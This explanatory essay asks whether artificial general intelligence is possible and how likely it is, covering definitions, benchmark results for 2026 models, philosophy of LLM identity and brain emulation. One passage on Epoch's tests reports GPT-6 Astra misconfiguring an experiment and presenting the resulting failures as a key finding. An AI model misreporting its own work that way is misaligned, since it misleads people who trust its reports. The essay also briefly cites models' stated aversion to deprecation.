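# Is artificial general intelligence possible, and how likely is it to arrive? The question that comes before its lifespan

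## What is being asked when people ask how long an AGI would last?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do, at least as well. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, and several companies now name it as their goal. A smaller, mostly philosophical literature covers what would follow if they succeeded, including how long such a system would last. Human minds fail along with the bodies they depend on. Software does not wear out in that way, and an operator can replace worn hardware, so an artificial mind might never need to age. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) asked whether it would be wrong for designers who could build an ageless mind to give it a limited life.

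An ageless system has no built-in tendency to decay, but it isn't immortal, because a fire, a war or an unpaid electricity bill can still end it. If it faces a 1% chance of destruction every year, however old it is, its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*. That chance falls to one half after about 69 years, which is shorter than the typical lifespan in a rich country, and to roughly 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years.

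Asking how long an AGI would last assumes that there will be one. Four questions come first: whether an AGI can exist, whether anyone will build one, when, and what kind of system it would be. The kind of system matters a good deal because the argument that an AGI would not age is based on how today's AI systems happen to work.

### What the systems are made of

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines artificial intelligence (AI) as machine-based systems that perform tasks typically requiring human intelligence, such as generating text. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at a human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which involve working with information, such as analysing data or programming, rather than physical work. Other definitions set different thresholds,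 and some people think existing systems already qualify as AGI. A superintelligence would far outperform humans on nearly all cognitive tasks.

None of these definitions includes consciousness. Gibson had in mind a conscious being with a moral claim on the people around it. A system could do all the cognitive work of a human without being conscious or having such a claim, and one could still ask how long it would last.

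The leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors as it processes an enormous number of examples. In a network trained on images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones whole faces, though no programmer specified either. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language.

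Training takes a great deal of compute, which is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train or run a system. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The money spent training an LLM buys a file of numbers. Anyone with the file, the matching software and enough chips can run the model, and a copy of the file works as well as the original, so an AGI built like today's LLMs could be ageless. This would not be true of every conceivable AGI. If a system's learning depended on the physical peculiarities of one chip, nobody could copy it, and the system would fail when the chip did. A whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does, could be copied. But if the simulation were faithful enough to include the brain's ageing,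 it might decline as the brain would, unless its programmers left that part out.

### Which thing would last?

Anthropic, an AI company, released an LLM called Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) includes a promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the retired model, though newer Claude models have taken over its ordinary work. Opus 3 lasted 22 months if one counts only the time before its retirement, has not ended if one counts its preserved weights or continued availability, and was an early stage of something still going on if one counts the whole series of Claude models.

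An AGI's lifespan could mean the lifespan of a running program, a stored set of weights, or a line of successor systems, and these can last for very different lengths of time.

The running program is the hardest of them to identify. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, describes an LLM as an abstract mathematical entity that appears in the world as many instances running at once. These instances don't each have their own machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on several conversations in parallel. No piece of hardware therefore corresponds to what a user would think they are talking to.

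Philosophers have therefore looked for the individual in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are dealing with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin lean towards the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware, though they also take seriously two candidates based on the personas that models adopt. If a provider switches models partway through a conversation, the same individual continues on Chalmers's view, but on the virtual-instance view a new one replaces it.

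The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no single entity lasts through even one conversation with an LLM. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a sweep of calculation through the network. Birch sees too little psychological connection between one pass and the next for anything to persist through both, so he considers the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. In Llama 3 70B, an LLM at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, they count 64,000 channels carrying these results into the prediction made at the 101st token: 8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens.

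That is a lot of information, and it makes "only the transcript" look like a poor description of what happens inside the network. But it may not settle the matter, because a computer can work out the stored results again from the transcript and the weights. A defender of Birch could therefore say that the stored results add speed but no new link between passes. Which side is right makes a large difference to lifespan. A forward pass takes a fraction of a second, while a conversation might take ten minutes or go on for weeks. The model considered as a mathematical function has no lifespan, just as the number seven has none. This is close to one of Chalmers's reasons for refusing to identify the individual with the model, which is that the function need not exist anywhere in the physical world and does not change as a conversation proceeds.

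Stored weights last as long as someone has a readable copy, and each additional copy makes their survival much more likely. If ten copies each ran an independent 10% risk of loss in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in ten billion. Real copies are seldom so independent, since one bankruptcy or court order could erase everything a company holds. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers only its own lifetime as a company. A developer that has released weights for public download cannot recall them, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so no single decision will delete every copy.

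But weights on a disk do nothing unless someone pays to run them, and in practice models come to an end because of that expense, not because they decay. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that withdrawing models from service is disrespectful to them, because many older Claude models express strong aversion to it. Keeping the weights does not resolve this complaint, since the models are still withdrawn. People disagree about what such output is evidence of, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about its models' moral status.

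A line of successive AI systems can outlive every system in it, much as a newspaper outlives its staff. Developers carry over methods and data from one model to the next, and Shanahan notes that a conversation a user makes public may end up in a later model's training data. But no particular method or piece of data has to last from the first system to the final one. "This AGI will be around for a thousand years" could be true of a line in which each system served for eighteen months, but the claim would then be more about an institution than a mind.

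Shanahan argues that people don't have to settle on one referent for the word "I" when an LLM produces it, and can switch between usages as the context suggests. That seems reasonable for a pronoun, but it works less well for a duration. The possible referents last anywhere from under a second to centuries, so a figure means very little unless it is clear which one it describes.

### Three senses of "possible"

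A crewed trip to another star is possible in principle, meaning that no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, however much time and resources it would take. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, and a ship moving at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe would need something like 75,000 years to get there.

The trip is not feasible at present, meaning that people could not do it with methods, money and materials they could realistically have. Nobody knows how to keep a crew alive for that long or how to move one much faster. Whether the trip is likely is a separate question, because governments might decline to pay for it even if someone had designed a workable ship.

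AGI raises the same three issues, and it is easy to argue about one while thinking about another. The argument that the brain is a physical system, and that computers can simulate physical systems, supports possibility in principle but has no bearing on the cost of building AGI. Someone who expects current methods to stall is talking about feasibility and can accept that argument in full. If AGI is impossible in principle, then it is not feasible and its probability is zero, but its being possible in principle leaves almost everything about its prospects open.

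The probabilities of these steps multiply. Someone might be 95% sure that AGI is possible in principle, give an 80% chance that it is feasible this century if it is possible, and give a 60% chance that someone builds it this century if it is feasible. Their probability of AGI this century would then be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be almost sure that AGI is possible in principle and still think it more likely than not that nobody will build it this century.

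### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline, and the most informative kind gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so they never fall, and subtracting an earlier one from a later one gives the chance that AGI arrives between those dates, which is 30% for the 2030s.

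This forecaster's median year is 2050, the year by which the probability of AGI reaches one half. The forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI will not have arrived by then, though news reports tend to turn a median into a prediction ("AGI by 2050"). The 20% left over at 2100 combines the chance that AGI arrives later with the chance that it never arrives. A person who put "never" above 50% would have no median year.

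Now suppose someone asks the same forecaster for a date, assuming AGI arrives this century. The futures without AGI by 2100 drop out of the calculation. The chance of arrival by 2040 becomes 40 out of 80, or one half, so the median moves from 2050 to 2040 even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

The second answer is conditional, meaning it says what would hold if something else were true. Most claims about an AGI's lifespan have this form. "If someone builds an AGI, its weights could outlast its makers" may be true even if nobody ever builds one, so a good argument that nobody will is not evidence against it. "An AGI will be running in the year 2200" is unconditional and can be true only if someone builds one. If the same forecaster gives a 25% chance that an AGI built by 2100 would lead to one still running in 2200, multiplying that by the 80% chance that one is built by 2100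 gives an unconditional chance of 20% by that route. The possibility that AGI is first built after 2100 would add a little to that.

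## What counts as AGI, and does any existing system qualify?

If an AGI already exists, a claim that begins "if someone builds an AGI" is no longer hypothetical. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that one does in a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the newsletter Latent Space summed up OpenAI president Greg Brockman's view as "AGI is here". By contrast, the forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Some of this disagreement comes from different readings of the evidence, but much of it comes from different definitions of AGI.

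The earliest definition in a short survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, dates from 1997 and comes from writing on international security. It required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, to reason with general knowledge, and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions are mostly based on what a system can do rather than on how it compares with the brain.

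### Doing most of the valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work without someone steering it and do better than people, not just match them. The charter makes no exception for physical work, so nursing and plumbing count. If desk work made up less than half of all work by value, a system that did every desk job perfectly would still not qualify. Surveys of AI researchers use two more demanding terms: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

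The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also required systems to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors before they counted as AGI. That might work as a contract trigger, but it is an odd way to classify a system, since a price war between AI companies could keep a very capable system from qualifying.

Nobody has tested AI across the whole economy, but there are tests on samples of paid work. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best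 system when the benchmark came out. That is still far short of "most" work, even among projects that need only a computer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried something similar on its own staff's work. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

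Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean doing 65% of the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may be passing the easier criteria, and a person still has to find and fix whatever is wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text the models under test could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Plenty of junior researchers would get a setting wrong, but Astra's write-up would have misled any reader who trusted it about the models being tested.

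Newer models did not change that conclusion in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

The result of "none on any task" doesn't show that AI can do none of Epoch's work. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. Still, the charter requires AI to do most valuable work better than people and without their help, and on this evidence the systems of late 2026 don't.

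### Grades instead of a finish line

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with grades. Its "Levels of AGI" scheme, by Morris and colleagues, rates how well a system performs and whether its abilities are narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. "Emerging" is below all of these, at roughly the level of an unskilled person. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, rates as Virtuoso but narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical skills would make a system more general, but the scheme doesn't require them.

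On this scheme, the general-purpose systems of about 2024 were Emerging AGI. It is much harder to say whether those of late 2026 are Competent. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried out Claude Fable 5.2 with a similar threshold in mind, which was to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told the model to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students, but stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

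Fable also built a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks people would have needed months to build it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. Fable fixed such problems within minutes once Mollick complained, but identified none of them on its own. Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI.

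A few trials chosen by one person can't establish how well a system does on "most tasks", and there is no agreed list of tasks. *Levels of AGI* also doesn't clearly accommodate a system that does a third of all cognitive tasks well, because it recognises only "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality instead. Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

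### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already proposed such a list. They define AGI as an AI whose skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. Each of the ten abilities on the list is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

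| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
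| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The list leaves out economic value and physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with a model of human abilities with 16 broad categories and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory categories, covering abilities such as smell, touch and movement.

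*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, points out that fixing the list in advance stops a system from passing by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks. But covering many abilities is different from coping with new conditions, and the definition doesn't settle whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so no later achievement in mathematics could raise a successor's score. The achievements of 2026 were remarkable ones. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, physicists whom OpenAI had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof on the Yang–Mills problem, which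 concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI had not released it. (The part of the problem that concerns the "mass gap" remains open.)

Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the hard part was spelling out every step in a form that a computer could verify.

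Few well-educated adults could follow these proofs, let alone find them. A system could produce all three and get no closer to 100 points, because the mathematics score is capped at 10. GPT-5 was weakest at storing new memories. Its weights do not change after training, so it keeps nothing from a conversation unless the software around it saves notes and feeds them back in later. A grader would have to decide whether such notes count as memory. If they don't, a model whose weights stay fixed can't score above 90, however much it improves at the other nine abilities.

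Poor memory arguably shouldn't rule out general intelligence. A professor who lost the ability to form new memories would also score below 100, but few people would conclude that the professor was no longer generally intelligent. The professor would probably have to stop working, though, so the score seems to be a better guide to whether a system could replace a person at work than to whether it is intelligent.

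### Learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to equating intelligence with skill, because a system can become skilled at almost any particular task with enough practice or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with no knowledge of chess. If Ana reaches a certain standard after fifty games and Ben reaches it after five thousand, they are equally skilled, but Ana is more intelligent by this definition.

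Chollet also created the ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. In the current version, ARC-AGI-3, a system plays small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page.

The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, has cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. MindStudio also explains that OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The older models on OpenAI's chart had less favourable conditions, so the chart exaggerates the improvement. The adapter doesn't make the score meaningless, though, since a product built on the model might well preserve its reasoning too.

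Chollet's own definition gives a further reason for caution. The score reflects how Astra learns within a game, but the definition also takes account of the knowledge and training it had beforehand. Large language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* rests on this kind of objection, that skills learned inefficiently do not amount to general intelligence, however many a system has.

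Results from a longer game are also mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game nearly ten years old, on the base difficulty. On the hardest setting it wins 17%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The models know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra wins 35% of runs on the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Comparing Astra with experts is harsh, but they became experts by playing, and a model whose weights stay fixed can't improve in quite that way, however many games it plays.

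### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, the group looks for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person is perfect or masters everything, and the human brain is only one way to build a mind. They also don't require superintelligence.

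They then sort the evidence by how demanding it is. The first level is the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation and requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one such test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues hold that leading LLMs had reached both levels. The superhuman level consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't think general intelligence requires. Nine months after they wrote, there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which looks like such a discovery, at least in mathematics.

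They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as calling this conclusion "straightforward" once people clear away certain confusions and avoid biases in favour of humans.

In 2026, LLMs scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games and helped to settle a problem that had been open since 1859. These results are hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. A better objection to calling these systems AGI is that their abilities are uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating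 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra came top overall on 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but did badly at software engineering.

People's abilities are uneven too, and we don't usually think a mathematician lacks general intelligence because she can't write software. But an AI system seems able to have one ability and lack another that normally accompanies it in a person. GPT-6 Astra could plan a pilot experiment but didn't notice that a fifth of the runs had returned nothing because of its own mistake. A person who could plan the experiment would usually have noticed. So it is risky to infer from a model's success on one task that it will manage a related one, though people make this inference about each other all the time.

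Chen and colleagues object to tests that require "instant learning", which is more than anyone asks of a person. But a critic can ask for much less, such as the ability to pick up a firm's habits on the job over a few months and keep them. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories suggests that this ability was missing in 2025. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument on physical skill, which matters very little to their definition, though a great deal to the charter's. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

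*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The complaint is fair, because LLMs could have general intelligence in the sense that an ordinary person does without being the AGI that companies are trying to build, which is supposed to do most of the work people do.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra has results on several of these measures, so it shows how far the answer depends on the definition.

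| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | It fell short on Epoch's tasks, and much valuable work is physical |
| Most or all human cognitive work, at least as well as people | Probably not | It did well on defined tasks and worse on those needing judgement |
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Yes | General-purpose systems had reached this level by about 2024 |
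| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Arguable | Nobody has an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It would need full marks on all ten abilities, including memory storage |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Unclear | It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, after a vast amount of training |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They applied the term to earlier and weaker models |

The definition in the second row fits most questions about AGI's arrival, because it covers the cognitive work people do without requiring a system to have a robot body or make a profit. "Probably not" is a judgement about late 2026 and could change quickly.

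### What is left of "possible"?

If Chen and colleagues are right about what "AGI" means, it already exists and is therefore possible. Questions about its lifespan are then about models that companies run, copy and retire. Someone who accepts their definition can still doubt that anyone will build a system able to do most human work, but would need another name for such a system.

Under the ten-ability score, the main doubt is whether people can build one system that does everything the test requires, including storing new memories. Educated adults can do all of it, and GPT-5 already scored above zero on nine of the ten abilities. Chollet's definition raises the similar question of whether machines can learn as efficiently as people do.

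The highest grade in *Levels of AGI*, Superhuman AGI, requires outperforming all humans at most tasks, which no person does. Human minds are therefore not direct evidence that it is possible, though AlphaGo shows that machines can be superhuman at one task.

No law of physics seems to rule out a system that meets the charter's definition, but whether a system meets it depends on prices as well as on what the system can do. When machines make some kind of work very cheap, that work may come to make up a smaller share of the economy, while work that only people can do makes up a larger share. A system could therefore outperform people at most valuable work at one decade's prices but not at the next decade's, even if it is just as capable as before.

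## Why think a machine could have general intelligence at all?

If the AI systems of late 2026 are not yet AGI, nobody can show that AGI is possible by pointing to an existing example. The main arguments that it is possible are older than these systems, and most start from the human brain, a physical thing that has general intelligence.

### The Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently worked out precise definitions of calculation by fixed rules. Turing's definition used an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with unlimited time and paper. It isn't a theorem, because "following a fixed procedure" is an informal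 idea, but the main attempts to make that idea precise have all led to the same set of computable functions.

Turing also proved that one "universal" machine can do the work of any other, given a description of that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. So if general intelligence consists of following some procedure, however long, an ordinary computer with enough memory and time could have it.

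Thinking may not consist only of following procedures. People recognise a friend's face without following any procedure they could write down. Covering everything a brain does requires the stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process as accurately as anyone likes. This is a claim about nature, and it could be false even if the Church–Turing thesis, which is about mathematical procedures, is true. Nobody has found a physical process that clearly violates it, except that a Turing machine can't predict random events such as the exact clicks of a Geiger counter. With a supply of random numbers, it can still produce clicks with the same statistics.

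In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the conversation test now called the Turing test. A nervous system varies continuously and a digital computer moves in discrete steps, but Turing argued that the questioner couldn't use this difference to tell them apart. For example, an analogue calculating machine asked for the value of pi might give a slightly different answer each time, and a digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among values close to 3.14.

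In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and much of the paper replies to objections. His friend Robin Gandy described it as propaganda more than philosophy. But Turing also suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, which is much closer to training a neural network than to programming an adult's knowledge by hand.

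### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the positive case in numbered premises, using "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The first of his two arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

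"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Chalmers excludes some obstacles, because otherwise the conclusion would be only that there will be AI unless something prevents it. If humans are unable to emulate a brain, premise 2 is false and the argument fails, because inability doesn't count as a defeater. A shortage of resources is a borderline case, since it could be a defeater or could mean that people never had the ability.

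Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ other than the brain seems to be one. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't require it to be a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but these would still be physical processes, and engineers might build a device that used them. The case for AGI can therefore survive even if some physical processes are not computable. Such a device might be impossible to copy, though, because quantum physics rules out exact copying of an unknown quantum state. It would then lack the ability to be copied, which could make an LLM ageless.

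Anyone who rejects premise 1 must believe that something non-mechanical affects what people do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a form in which a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

Premise 3 is less controversial than it looks. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, as do definitions of AGI based on cognitive work. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no real rain, a simulated accountant would produce real accounts, and so would do the kind of work these definitions measure.

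Premise 2 is by far the hardest to assess, because Chalmers supports it in two different ways. First, he argues that computers can simulate microscopic physics to any precision, which is the stronger claim about computing and nature described earlier. A human brain contains more than 10^26 atoms, and nobody expects to build a computer that could track them all, so this argument supports only the claim that simulating a brain is possible in principle. Second, he argues that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. For people to actually be able to simulate a brain, a model far coarser than one that tracks every atom has to be good enough.

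Artificial general intelligence might be possible, because an emulation in Chalmers's sense has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour. It doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say on a given day. Similarly, weather models can simulate realistic weather even though they can't forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead.

### How far brain emulation has got

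Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues set a higher standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). They call a model a simulation if it matches what a brain does, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal processes. Even a minimal emulation would need nearly all the neurons, their different types, and an accurate map of the synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. A complete map of these connections is called a connectome.

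| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Predict neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of a brain of 420–460 mm³ | Proof of concept only |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of a brain of over a million mm³ | Proof of concept only |

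A wiring map doesn't show how the neurons behave, so researchers also need recordings of their activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. Even in the roundworm, researchers have recorded only about half the nervous system. The usual method takes 1 to 30 snapshots a second, typically too slow to keep up with neurons' firing.

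Maps of larger brains are expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for a mouse connectome. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. The checking works out to $100–300 per neuron, or about $9–26 trillion for a human brain at the same rate. That rate should fall, because recent AI methods have cut tracing errors about tenfold. The Allen Institute, which has a scientist on the 2025 assessment, says human brain emulation will eventually happen, probably in a few decades.

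The fruit fly is the best test so far of how well a brain's wiring map can predict its activity. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a model of the whole fly brain in which each neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

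In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of this model in a simulated body, walking to food, grooming itself and eating. According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation non-profit, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. A handful of neurons in the brain model steered separate controllers that could already produce fly-like movement, and the team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. Vision had almost no influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

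Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how little such a video can prove. They attached a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's neurons into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs. A randomly wired network in place of the connectome would probably have done as well, because only the added network was trained. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agrees in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is not a full copy.

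*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training nothing. It ran a network of 172,433 neurons, covering a fly's brain and nerve cord, in a simulated body, and compared it with a shuffled version in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls with the real wiring and 18% with the shuffled wiring, so it matters which neurons connect to which.

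But the network did less of the navigating than those figures suggest. A hand-written rule turned the fly towards or away from a smell, and the network gave that rule essentially one number, for how attractive the smell was. When the researchers deleted the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells, the fly stopped finding food. When they then held the number at roughly its normal value, with the region still missing, the fly found every source in all 20 runs.

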